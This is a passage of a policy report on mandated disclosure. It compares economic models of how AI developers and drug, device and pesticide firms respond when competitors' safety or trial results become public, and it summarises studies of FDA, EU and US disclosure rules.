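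A competitor's decision to pursue also depends on how much it would lose in an accident. In the example, the entrant would lose 100, four times as much as the incumbent. If it would lose only 50, the threshold u would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the entrant would pursue on weaker signs of progress. Neither company's payoff includes harm to people outside the two companies. Ding acknowledges that even an unrewarded warning could increase total harm if it protects the incumbent's own users while pursuit endangers everyone else.

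Ding shows that rewards still increase both warnings and pursuit under a broad class of other assumptions about reporting costs, and when the entrant's own costs are uncertain. When those entrant costs are uncertain, the share of warnings from advanced laboratories rises slightly with the reward, so an official would have a faint sign that something had changed. A bigger limitation for assessing a mandate is that the model holds constant how often developers find danger, although having to publish the results may discourage testing.

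### Telling defenders in confidence

A confidential report could help defenders without alerting the entrant. Ding adds this option to the example with b = 4, so the incumbent can publish, report privately or stay silent. A private report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it reduces accident risk by 0.02 instead of 0.03. That makes it worth 3.75 to the incumbent, 0.25 less than a public warning.

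The option to report privately reduces the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 60.61 to 8.33 percent. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the entrant pursues, so it prefers the private route when the chance of pursuit exceeds 0.25/3, or 8.33 percent. If the entrant pursued more often than that, no advanced laboratory would warn in public, and the entrant would be pursuing only laboratories that weren't ahead. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately, while the others all publish. Total reporting also rises, from 18 to 31 percent of dangerous findings among advanced laboratories and from 28 to 33 percent among the rest. Because both routes earn the same outside reward, raising that reward no longer increases the chance of pursuit after each warning.

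In the same example, if confidential reports are compulsory and nothing leaks, every dangerous finding reaches some defenders and none reaches the entrant. Accident risk then falls by 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.40 percentage points. The voluntary rows below are Ding's results, and the two compulsory rows extend Ding's model.

| Reporting rule | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
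|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 8.33% | −0.1593 |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory and confidential | No public warnings | −0.40 |

Leaks would reduce the benefit of compulsory private reports. If a report leaked to the entrant half the time, and the entrant pursued each time, the added risk would cancel out the defenders' work.

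O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, interviewed 66 experts and then proposed a system of this kind, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws to the maintainer before telling the public. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability, whether a developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator, would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for the threatened infrastructure. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture.

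Their worked example is fictional but closely resembles Mythos. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cyber security agency. The agency checks the result, and the government and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. The example gives defenders far more time than they had in 2026 before another company's model came close.

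O'Brien and colleagues argue that a response can work if malicious actors either don't know that a capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Anthropic announced the capability and relied on restricting access. That protection lasts only until someone else builds a comparable model, and the announcement may have encouraged others to try.

Their proposal would still inform some competitors, however. They count AI companies among the defenders and want developers to get an overview of dangerous capabilities, partly so that each can check its own models. If a coordinator told OpenAI what Anthropic had found, the news would reach the company most able to act on it. The coordinator could ask other companies to run a certain test without saying why, but an unusual request might be enough of a clue. The experts told O'Brien and colleagues that fear of losing trade secrets already discourages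 companies from reporting to government, and that companies also hesitate to share results with one another because they are unsure whether antitrust law allows it.

The main objection to confidential disclosure is that the evidence reaches fewer defenders. Project Glasswing gave the model to about 50 organisations, and many others with software to protect had to wait. When OpenAI expanded its own programme, it criticised this approach in general terms, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI was promoting a rival product, but the problem is real, because an official who chooses the recipients will overlook some who needed the warning.

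Under Ding's formula, if pursuit is certain after a public warning and private reports never leak, a compulsory public warning is safer only when it reduces risk by at least d1 more than a private report does. If d1 is 0.04 and private reports reduce risk by 0.02, public warnings would have to reduce it by more than 0.06, three times as much.

Whether to disclose a software flaw privately or publicly may depend on how far the repair has progressed. A private report is enough at first, because only the maintainer can write the official fix. Every hospital, bank and household that uses the software then has to install it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working exploits while many users had yet to install the fix. A public warning at that stage therefore protects people whom no coordinator could have listed.

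## Waiting for a competitor's results

A firm can also respond to mandated disclosure by waiting. If a law will soon make competitors publish their results, a firm planning a similar project can let them pay for the experiment and then decide whether to go ahead. Waiting lengthens the lag, and it can begin before anyone publishes, because firms act on the results they expect to see. Nearly all the evidence that firms wait comes from drug trials.

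### Two firms and one expensive trial

In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues model two firms with similar drugs. Each can run a trial in period 1 or wait until period 2. A trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success earns π. Money earned in period 2 is worth a fraction δ of the same amount in period 1. With probability ρ the two drugs must succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. If one firm goes first, there is a probability α that the other sees its result before deciding whether to run a trial. A disclosure law raises α. If both drugs succeed, each firm earns only λπ, and a low λ means that they compete for the same patients.

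Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = $40 million, π = $100 million, p = 0.5, δ = 0.85 and ρ = 0.3. Assume at first that the drugs don't compete (λ = 1). A firm that runs its trial immediately expects to earn pπ − c = $10 million.

A firm that waits and sees its competitor succeed raises its own chance of success to ρ + (1 − ρ)p = 0.65. The trial is then worth 65 − 40 = 25. If it sees the competitor fail, its chance drops to (1 − ρ)p = 0.35, and it saves its money because 35 is less than 40. If it sees nothing, the trial is still worth 10. Waiting is therefore worth

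δ × [α × 0.5 × 25 + (1 − α) × 10] = 0.85 × (10 + 2.5α).

This exceeds 10 when α is above about 0.71. Both firms start at once if competitors report 68 percent of the time, but at 78 percent each would rather let the other go first. The change is abrupt because the numbers make the two options almost equal to begin with.

If both firms wait, neither learns anything, and each gets only 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. So in one kind of equilibrium, one firm starts and becomes the incumbent, while the other waits and becomes the entrant. In another kind, each firm starts immediately with probability 0.71/α, which is 90 percent when α is 0.78 and 71 percent when disclosure is certain (α = 1). In this second kind, both firms sometimes wait and lose a period without learning anything.

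Competition for the same patients gives firms a different reason to wait. Suppose one drug's result gives no information about the other drug (ρ = 0), but each firm earns only 70 if both succeed (λ = 0.7). Starting alongside the competitor is worth 2.5. A firm that waits and is sure to see the result can enter only if the competitor fails, so waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.25. The competitor's failure is now a reason to enter, rather than a reason to give up as in the first case.

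Cunningham and colleagues show that full disclosure can lower welfare, which they define as profits plus the benefit to patients. If each successful drug in the first case is also worth 50 to patients, welfare is 70 when both firms start at once. It is about 59 when disclosure is certain and one firm waits. Together the firms gain 0.6, while patients lose 11.2. Delay accounts for 2.4 of the patients' loss. The other 8.8 comes from drugs that would have worked but that the second firm never tried, because its competitor's drug had failed. The calculation leaves out the value of disclosure in helping doctors and patients choose treatments, which is one of the main reasons for such laws.

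The model also depends heavily on how much a firm loses by being late. In the example, a success earns 100 once, whenever it comes. In the proof that firms may wait in order to learn, Cunningham and colleagues instead let an early success earn money in both periods and a late one only in the second. Waiting is then never the more profitable choice. With the numbers above, a firm would earn 52.5 by starting now and at most 25.5 by waiting, even if it could learn everything from the competitor's result. Their conclusion holds only with the one-time payoffs that they use in their welfare proof, so it applies best where a late product loses little of the time in which it can earn money.

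### The 2017 rule on trial results

Since January 2017, a US rule called the Final Rule has required drug makers to post trial results whether or not the FDA has approved the drug. The 2007 law had required this only for approved products. The rule covers trials from Phase 2 onwards. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety on a few dozen people, Phase 2 tests whether it works on up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 tries to confirm the result on a larger group.

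Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared industry-sponsored trials before and after the rule took effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 results reported within 24 months | 68% | 78% |
| The same, for unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| The same, for successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Nearly 70% | Below 50% |
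| Active sites in a cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

The rule seems to have changed reporting. Many of the additional reports arrived at or just after the one-year deadline, and most concerned unsuccessful trials. Development slowed at about the same time. Firms took longer to finish each trial and to start the next, and they recruited patients at fewer hospitals and clinics.

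These figures alone cannot show that the rule caused the slowdown. Anything else that made trials slower or more expensive around 2017 would produce the same pattern, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs or new trial technology might explain it. The size of the response is also puzzling, because reporting rose by only ten percentage points while the median trial took 200 days longer. A small change in disclosure can change the decision of a firm that was almost indifferent, as in the example, but it is harder to believe that so many firms were.

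The timing also leaves the cause unclear. Trials that started in 2016 already had a completion rate about 29 percent lower than those that started in 2010, and for trials that started in 2017 it was 48 percent lower. Regulators had announced the rule in 2014, and many trials that began in 2016 would finish under it, so firms may have been preparing for it. But a gradual slowdown with some other cause would look similar. Many of the later trials were also still running during the pandemic, though Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded everything after March 2020.

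Trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors offer a rough comparison. The share reporting results within two years rose much more, from around 20 to around 60 percent, but these trials slowed down little or not at all. This makes it less likely that the paperwork itself delayed trials. It doesn't rule out a change that affected only companies, such as a shift towards more complicated drugs.

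The best evidence that firms wait for competitors' results comes from cancer trials whose competitors had finished but not yet reported. Before 2017, the number of related trials with results pending made no measurable difference to how soon a firm completed its own trial. Afterwards, doubling that number was associated with a fall of about 0.35 percentage points in the monthly chance of completion, which averaged 1.8 percent. A general rise in costs would not obviously produce this pattern, because it would slow trials whether or not related results were pending.

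Even so, firms may have been hiding their own results rather than waiting for a competitor's. The one-year reporting deadline runs from the date a trial is completed, so a firm can keep its results from competitors for longer by finishing later. Cunningham and colleagues mention both motives, and a slower trial is consistent with either. Waiting to learn lengthens the lag because the firm that waits is a potential entrant, but a firm that hides its results may be the incumbent, whose delay would shorten the lag.

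They also tested whether firms learn from one another. When drugs that act on the body in the same way succeeded in Phase 2, firms became more likely to start a Phase 2 trial of their own, and when such drugs failed, less likely. Results for drugs that treat the same kind of disease had the opposite effect, with a competitor's success discouraging new trials and its failure encouraging them. The model includes both reactions, the first from shared science and the second from a shared market. When the comparison is limited to the same drug in the same year, the market effect disappears, but the encouragement from successes with the same mechanism remains.

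Measuring how much of the slowdown comes from waiting requires a model fitted to the data. Cunningham and colleagues have built one in which a firm decides each period how many trial sites to run, knowing that more sites give it better information but that it may also learn from competitors' results without running more sites. In this model, a firm runs fewer sites when more results are pending, and the reduction is steeper when disclosure is more likely. So far they have tested their estimation method only on simulated data, where its estimates were close to the true values, and they have not calculated how long trials would have taken without the rule.

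### The 2007 law and abandoned projects

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the earlier law in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, using 6,537 industry drug projects between 2002 and 2012. Firms suspended more projects after 2007. They suspended 11 percent of projects in an average year, and the annual chance of suspension was 4.7 percentage points higher under the law, after adjusting for differences among firms and projects.

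Hsu and colleagues compared how much changed after the 2007 law in diseases where industry ran different shares of the projects. Medical journals had begun to require trial registration a few years earlier, and university researchers had largely complied because they want to publish. The law therefore changed less in diseases where universities ran many of the trials. When industry's share of the projects in a disease was 20 percentage points higher, suspensions rose by 4.9 percent more after the law, and new Phase 2 and Phase 3 projects fell by 6.5 percent more. The 2008 financial crisis could explain this pattern only if it affected projects in industry-dominated diseases more, and the results held up when the researchers checked for this.

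Before the law, a firm was less likely to suspend a project after competitors working on the same disease had suspended theirs, presumably because it expected a larger market. After the law, this tendency weakened or reversed, mainly among firms with few recent successes. Firms paid most attention to failures at competitors with good records. Hsu and colleagues conclude that detailed reports let firms learn from one another's failures instead of just seeing that a competitor had left.

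The 2007 law cannot have forced firms to disclose most of the failures from which competitors supposedly learned, because a drug that fails usually never wins approval, and the law did not require results for drugs without approval. Firms did have to register the designs of their trials, and some posted results voluntarily, so more information was public than before.

Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) gives more direct evidence that firms drop projects after a competitor fails. By Wang's account, news of a competitor's failure raised the exit rate of a firm's own projects in the same area of technology by 23 percent. Krieger studied how firms respond to such news, not to a disclosure law, so his result supports the learning step in the model but doesn't show whether firms slow down while they wait for a competitor's results.

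Dropping a project can be good for patients if the drug would have harmed them. Hsu and colleagues found that approved drugs whose development began after the 2007 law drew 49 percent fewer reports of serious side effects per year, or about 89 fewer per drug. They take this as a sign of better quality. But the reports aren't adjusted for the number of patients, so a drug that few people take would also look safe. The data end in 2017, so any drug begun after the law had to reach the market within ten years to be included, and drugs that succeed that quickly may differ from the rest.

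They then tried to estimate the effect on public health. For the 20 diseases that caused the greatest loss of healthy years of life worldwide, they compared the years lost in 2000 and 2016. The loss fell by 8.27 percent for diseases where the number of active drug projects grew faster after the law than for the typical disease, and rose by 4.21 percent for the others. If the slower group had matched the 8.27 percent fall, people would have lost 7.6 million fewer healthy years. But when they divided the diseases by growth in serious side effects instead, the loss fell by 8.76 percent, or 10.2 million years, in the group with less growth.

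Neither figure is a good measure of the law's effect. Each compares two halves of a group of 20 diseases at only two dates, and many other things changed the burden of those diseases over the 16 years. A drug project that a firm abandoned in 2009 might not have reached many patients by 2016 even if the firm had continued it. Both estimates use the same diseases, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net effect. Hsu and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open.

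### More trials of old drugs

Wang (2024), in *Learning from Failure*, studied the same 2017 rule as Cunningham and colleagues and found an apparently opposite effect. She compared medical conditions where sponsors had previously reported few results, so the rule should have revealed the most, with conditions where reporting was already common. New trials increased by 11.9 percent in the first group relative to the second. The difference became clear a year after the rule took effect and persisted.

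Almost all of the increase came from trials of existing drugs. Trials involving a new drug did not increase, and Wang's estimate for them is slightly negative but not statistically significant. The summaries of new trials also became more similar to the summaries of other sponsors' earlier trials, but only if those earlier trials had posted results. This suggests that researchers were reading the results and building on them. Sponsors were most likely to start more trials in conditions where they had little experience.

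Wang and Cunningham and colleagues disagree partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues measure how quickly a company moves a drug from one trial to the next, while Wang counts how many trials begin. A company could take longer over each new drug while others start more trials of existing drugs. There is reason to expect this, because researchers already know a lot about an existing drug's safety and so gain less by waiting for a competitor's result, and a published failure may show them an untried use or dose.

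The comparisons differ too. Wang's method removes anything that affects all conditions equally. In a hypothetical case where trials fell from 100 to 95 in the conditions most exposed to the rule and from 100 to 85 in the others, it would show a relative increase of about 12 percent, even though trials had declined in both groups. Cunningham and colleagues would see the general decline, but they could not tell how much of it came from the rule.

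The same distinction helps interpret the evidence on the 2007 law. Hsu and colleagues found a fall in industry projects for new drugs, while the increase Wang found was in existing drugs. Together the studies suggest that disclosure makes companies more cautious about new drugs and moves some research towards cheaper variations on old ones. This interpretation is plausible but unproven, because no one has yet measured both effects with the same data and method.

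One conflict between the studies is harder to explain. In Hsu and colleagues' data, a competitor's failure in the same disease made firms more likely to quit after 2007, but in Cunningham and colleagues' data, a failure in the same kind of disease made firms more likely to start a trial. Hsu and colleagues group all the drugs for a disease together, while Cunningham and colleagues separate drugs that share a mechanism from drugs that share a market. If many of the drugs Hsu and colleagues grouped together worked in the same way, learning could outweigh competition in their results. The studies may also differ because the market effect in Cunningham and colleagues' data is fragile.

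Wang also found that sponsors with many trials already subject to the reporting rule started fewer trials covered by it, although their total number of new trials was no different from other sponsors'. They seem to have shifted towards research they would not have to report.

### Releasing an AI model before or after a rival

An AI developer can learn from a competitor's release as a drug company learns from a competitor's trial. An accident with the competitor's model warns a developer with a similar model, and a release without one gives that developer some reassurance. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analyze the choice between releasing a model and waiting. Each of two developers can release its model in period 1, or hold it back, test it privately, and decide in period 2 whether to release it. A release reveals for certain whether the model is safe. A private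 test catches an unsafe model only some of the time but never flags a safe one.

A developer that holds back can lose part of its market. If its competitor releases first and the model is safe, the competitor keeps more than half of the customers in period 2. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage, including the data that early users provide and the trouble of switching to another model.

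Their formulas show how the two motives conflict. As an invented example, suppose the developers' models have the same flaws, so both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 13 percent chance that they are unsafe. A safe model earns $100 million per period if its developer has the market to itself. The developer of an unsafe model incurs $900 million in liability and then withdraws it. Two developers that release at the same time split the profit or liability evenly, and both periods count equally.

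If both developers release at once, each expects a profit of half of (0.87 × 200 − 0.13 × 900), or $28.5 million. The other amounts depend on how good the tests are and how many customers the first mover keeps. The table shows one developer's profits in millions of dollars.

| Unsafe models that tests catch | First mover's share in period 2 | Both hold back | Both release | Releases alone | Holds back while the other releases | What happens |
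|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 32.4 | 28.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | Both release |
| 75% | 80% | 17.9 | 28.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | Both release |
| 75% | 52% | 17.9 | 28.5 | 15.2 | 41.8 | Both hold back |

In the first row, each developer would earn more if both held back and tested. But each does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release too early. In the second row, the tests are weaker and would miss too much, so an early release is the better choice for both. In the third row, the first mover keeps almost no advantage. Each developer would rather let the other take the risk, so neither releases, although together they would earn more if at least one did.

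Choi and colleagues find the same two problems, premature release and too little release, when the developers' models are only partly alike. Premature release is more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger. In many cases it is also more likely when the models are more similar, because similarity raises the chance that both are safe and will have to compete for customers later. As the risk increases, the typical problem changes from premature release to too little release. At very high risk, neither developer wants to go first, and their joint profit is also highest if neither does.

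"Too little" here means too little for the developers' profits. If an accident would do much more harm to the public than the developers would pay for, society may be better off when both hold back, even in the third row. Choi and colleagues show that this generally holds when the harm is large and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first.

Their model has little direct bearing on a disclosure law, because it assumes that the results of tests on unreleased models stay private. Extending the example suggests what a law could change. Suppose each developer had to publish its test result before period 2, and the two tests missed flaws independently. Since the models share the same flaws, both developers could learn of a flaw from either test. Tests that each catch 90 percent of unsafe models would together catch 99 percent. In the first row, holding back would then be worth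 $42.9 million to each developer if the other also held back, compared with $39.6 million from releasing alone, so both could safely wait.

Disclosure would make joint caution possible but wouldn't guarantee it. If one developer expected the other to release, it would release as well, because $28.5 million is still more than $17.4 million. The example also depends on developers publishing before release, which the American state laws don't require.

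### Whether AI moves too fast for waiting

Whether a firm can wait for a competitor's results depends on how much of its product's earning life it would lose by waiting. Drug companies can wait because a successful drug sells for years. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, which seems to leave little time to wait, but results in AI also arrive faster.

In the first drug example, if disclosure is certain, waiting is worthwhile as long as the firm loses less than 20 percent of the project's value by doing so. If a drug sells for ten years and waiting for a competitor's result takes up one of them, the firm loses about 10 percent, so it waits. A developer whose model will be competitive for six months would lose a third of that time by waiting two months, so it goes ahead. If the competitor's result were due in two weeks, the developer would lose about 8 percent and would wait.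 Short product cycles therefore rule out long waits, but a developer might still delay a large training run by a few weeks to see how a competitor's new method performs.

A strong first-mover advantage discourages developers from waiting for a competitor's results. Choi and colleagues expect the advantage to be large in AI, and a developer that believes a small lead will compound would give up much more than a few weeks of sales by waiting. Followers' steady releases give little sign that they are waiting, but no study has measured whether any AI developer slowed down to read a competitor's evidence.

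The AI laws also don't make developers disclose failed projects, though news of failure is what makes waiting most valuable in the drug model. In the first example, a firm gains from waiting only because it can avoid a trial after a competitor fails. The 2017 drug rule makes firms publish failures, but California's transparency reports don't cover abandoned training runs or methods that didn't work. A developer that waited for such news would usually hear nothing and couldn't tell whether its competitor had failed or just hadn't finished.

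If a future law required developers to publish failures, smaller developers would probably change their plans the most. Hsu and colleagues found that after the 2007 law, publicly traded drug firms with less access to money abandoned more projects than other firms did, in the diseases where the law revealed the most. A start-up that can pay for only one large training run has a similar reason to find out what failed elsewhere before starting, while a company that can afford ten may prefer to try a method itself.

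## Using an earlier applicant's evidence to win approval: drugs, devices and pesticides

A competitor's evidence can help a firm decide what to build and when. If the product needs official approval, the firm can also shorten the approval lag by relying on that evidence instead of its own.

A later applicant can benefit from earlier applicants' evidence in three ways, which the rules for drugs, medical devices and pesticides combine differently. If the evidence is public, the applicant can read what the first firm found and plan better tests, but still has to run them. The law may also let the regulator count the first firm's results in the later applicant's favour, even if the applicant has never seen them. A disclosure law does not by itself give this permission. Finally, the regulator may publish a standard after reviewing earlier products, and applicants can learn from it which tests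 to run and how the regulator will judge the results.

### Generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of a drug that another company developed. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the maker of a generic can win approval without repeating the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. Instead, it has to show that its copy is bioequivalent, meaning that it acts in the body in more or less the same way as the original. The FDA then applies its conclusions about the original to the copy.

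The Federal Trade Commission's *Emerging Health Care Issues* (2009) estimated that a generic drug takes three to five years to develop and costs $1 million to $5 million. It expected a later version of a biologic, a large protein made in living cells, to take eight to ten years and cost $100 million to $200 million. Nobody could copy a biologic exactly at the time, so a later version would only be similar to the original, and its maker would need to run more tests of its own. Biologics are also harder to manufacture, so the extra testing accounts for only part of the difference.

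A generic maker relies on the FDA's finding that the original drug is safe and effective, so it gets this help without reading the original maker's data. The Federal Trade Commission notes that this kind of reliance discloses nothing to the later applicant or the public. Permission to rely on earlier evidence can therefore save an entrant years even where that evidence stays secret.

The original maker first gets a period of exclusivity, during which competitors cannot rely on its evidence. In the United States this lasts five years for a drug with a new active ingredient and three years for new clinical studies of an existing drug. Exclusivity is separate from a patent, which stops competitors from selling the invention. If no patent blocked it, a competitor could apply sooner by running its own full set of trials.

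The European Union protects the original maker's data in two stages. For eight years after approval, competitors cannot rely on the data, and for another two they cannot sell a product approved using it, as Sidley explains in *EU Pharma Package* (2026). A new use with a significant clinical benefit can add a year. A new law cuts the basic second stage to one year, with extensions that can bring total protection to 11 years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). RAPS reports in *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) that the law enters into force on December 23, 2026, and HSF Kramer expects its main rules to apply 24 months later (*Overview and Legislative Timeline*, 2026). If a company wins approval for a drug in January 2030 and earns no extension, a generic maker could apply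 in January 2038 and start selling in January 2039, a year sooner than under the old rules.

People disagree about how long exclusivity should last. Makers of biologics wanted 12 to 14 years, and the Federal Trade Commission opposed this. It argued that patents and high prices already rewarded innovation, and that the original makers would keep 70 to 90 percent of their market share for years after a competitor arrived. It also feared that long exclusivity would draw research money into low-risk studies of proven drugs. But it accepted that exclusivity might be justified for a biologic that nobody could patent. In 2010 Congress gave biologics 12 years of exclusivity.

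A generic maker that persuades a court that a drug's patent is invalid also produces a result that later generic applicants can use. Hatch-Waxman therefore lets the first to challenge a patent sell its generic for 180 days before the FDA approves another. A bad side effect is that some original makers have paid the challenger to drop its case and stay off the market, and the 180-day rule can then keep other generics out too.

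### Clinical reports that competitors can read

Europe goes further than the United States in publishing the evidence itself. In October 2016 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, with more than 100 online at launch, according to Citeline's *It's Started*. The agency suspended the policy in 2018 and later prepared to bring it back in stages, requiring companies to justify any redactions (Citeline, *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*). Covington & Burling's *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (2024) reports that the policy extends to every new application from April 2025, including those that companies withdraw or the agency rejects.

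A competitor may read these reports but may not use them to support an application, because the data protection period still applies and the agency's terms of use forbid it.

Competitors can also ask the agency for documents that it hasn't published. cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* describes how an unnamed pharmaceutical company requested PTC Therapeutics' clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Translarna had won conditional approval in 2014. The agency agreed to release the report with some redactions. PTC sued, lost in the EU's General Court in 2018, and appealed. MSD Animal Health and Intervet brought a similar case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

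In January 2020 the EU's highest court rejected both appeals. The agency did not have to presume that a whole report was confidential, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). Before the agency decides, a company that objects must identify the passages whose release could harm it and explain how. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data isn't enough.

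PTC also objected that disclosure during its data protection period might undermine the agency's later decisions on generic versions. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that those would be separate decisions, and that the procedure for PTC's own drug was already closed. A competitor may therefore be able to read a report years before it can rely on it to win approval.

The companies had argued that a full report would give competitors a roadmap to faster development. The EU courts rejected this argument, as Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* reports. The IPKat's *the right of public to access documents* (2020) explains that the agency had withheld details of manufacturing and quality, and that a competitor would still have to carry out its own studies and trials. Even so, a competitor could use the report to choose a better dose or avoid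 a trial design that failed. The rulings depend on what the companies had proved, so they don't show how much time a competitor would save this way.

### Why the first medical device waits longest

Better evidence on review times comes from high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and silicone breast implants. In the United States, makers of these devices must submit clinical evidence to the FDA for premarket approval. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, collected 847 successful applications filed between 1977 and 2007, in 249 narrow categories that the FDA calls product codes (a journal version appeared in 2017). In each category, Stern compared the pioneer with the first follower to apply after the FDA had approved the pioneer.

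The pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer under review than the first followers. This comparison adjusts for the year, the medical specialty, the company's experience with the FDA and any priority status. If the average first follower had faced the pioneer's review time, it would have reached the market about seven months later than it did. Once Stern left the pioneers out, the order of entry made no measurable difference to review time, so later followers gained little more than the first.

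A pioneer has the market to itself for 3.8 years on average, so a seven-month delay matters. Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs 8 percent of a device's lifetime revenue. The estimate relies on a report by Medtronic, a large device maker, that 38 percent of its revenue in one year came from products launched in the previous three years. That isn't the same as the share of lifetime revenue that a device earns in its first three years. The estimate also treats postponed sales as lost.

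The FDA may take longer to review the first device in a product code because it needs time to understand a new technology. Stern tested this explanation with heart devices. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later designs new product codes, although it had long understood how defibrillators work. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the FDA should have reviewed the first device in each new code quickly.

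Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function. The first device in a product code still took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer to win approval after she accounted for whether it was also the first in its group. Being first in the group made no measurable difference. But with only eight groups, this second estimate is very imprecise, and an added delay of nearly ten months for new technology would also fit the data.

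Stern favors the explanation that neither the company nor the FDA knows at first what a good application should contain. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a tube that keeps an artery open and releases medicine, in 2002. It did not publish guidance on how it would evaluate these stents until 2008, after five companies had applied. Stern compared review times for four kinds of heart device before and after the FDA published guidance on them.

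| Device | Guidance published | Average review before (months) | Average review after (months) | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

When Stern matched these applications with similar ones for devices without guidance, she estimated that guidance cut review by 6.1 months, or 41 percent. That would be nearly all of the pioneer's disadvantage. However, only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. The FDA also chose when to publish, and it may have done so only after it had learned to evaluate the devices quickly. In addition, the data include only devices that the FDA had approved. An application from 2011 that was still waiting would be missing, which makes review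 after the guidance look faster than it was. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 to avoid this problem.

Her data also can't separate what the FDA learned from what followers learned. The FDA publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness evidence for each high-risk device it approves, so a follower could have written a better application by reading the summary for the pioneer's device.

### New drugs show the opposite pattern

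The FDA reviews the first new drugs for a disease faster than later ones. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010) studied 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006. Review took 3.6 months longer for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of entry. This pattern depended more on the disease than on the company, which suggests that the FDA was responding to patients who needed a treatment rather than to industry lobbying. Stern also found longer reviews for later entrants, with each later place adding about 2 percent to review time in her sample of 693 drugs.

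Each of these later drugs is a new drug, not a generic, and needs its own trials, so its maker cannot formally rely on what an earlier company proved. The standard for a good application is also set before the first company applies, because nearly every new drug goes through the same three phases of trials. Device trials vary much more, and a pioneer has to help work out what the FDA will accept. This would explain why followers gain from a pioneer's application in devices but not in new drugs.

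Votes by the FDA's outside advisers fit this explanation. In a preliminary analysis of 110 meetings, Stern found that advisers with recent financial ties to industry were about 18 percent more likely than others to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The difference came from advisers with ties to the applicant's competitors. They may have wanted the pioneer's approval to make approval easier for the companies they worked with. Stern also mentions a more innocent possibility, that people who are optimistic about medical technology are more likely both to work with industry and to vote in favour.

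### When the first device becomes the reference

Most moderate-risk devices take a route called 510(k). The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA clears it largely on that basis. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites average costs of $24 million for this route and $75 million for premarket approval.

A moderate-risk device that resembles nothing on the market has no reference to cite. Since 1997, its maker has been able to use the De Novo route, which requires showing that certain precautions are enough to keep the device safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it publishes those precautions as requirements for the whole category. Later makers can then use the published requirements and cite the device as their reference, without paying for either or waiting for an exclusivity period to end.

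The Institute of Medicine judged in 2011 that the 510(k) process, which compares each device with an earlier one, was not sufficient to establish safety. Small differences can add up when the earlier device was itself cleared by comparison with an older one. If each generation were 5 percent stiffer than the last, after ten generations the device would be 63 percent stiffer than the original.

Makers of high-risk devices can use the 510(k) route only if the FDA moves the whole category to a lower class. The FDA took about ten years to do this for soft contact lenses and announced the change in 1994. The delay was partly due to the law on data. Rogers notes that the evidence the FDA needed was in companies' premarket applications and was not public. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to use most of the data in such an application, starting six years after it approved the device, to approve another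 device, set a standard or reclassify a category.

Reclassification brought in many more competitors. Rogers compared device categories that moved from high to moderate risk with similar ones that did not. Patent filings and submissions to the FDA roughly tripled relative to the comparison groups, and entry by companies new to device approval rose tenfold. Serious injuries and deaths did not increase significantly, but some of these harms did rise, and the estimates may be too imprecise to rule out a real increase. The change also relaxed the requirements as a whole, so the new entry cannot all be attributed to reliance on earlier applicants' evidence.

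### What society loses when followers skip tests

A test that a company would rather skip may be valuable to everyone choosing between products. Grennan and Town studied this with stents for heart arteries. European rules required makers to show only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked, which often took a large randomised trial.

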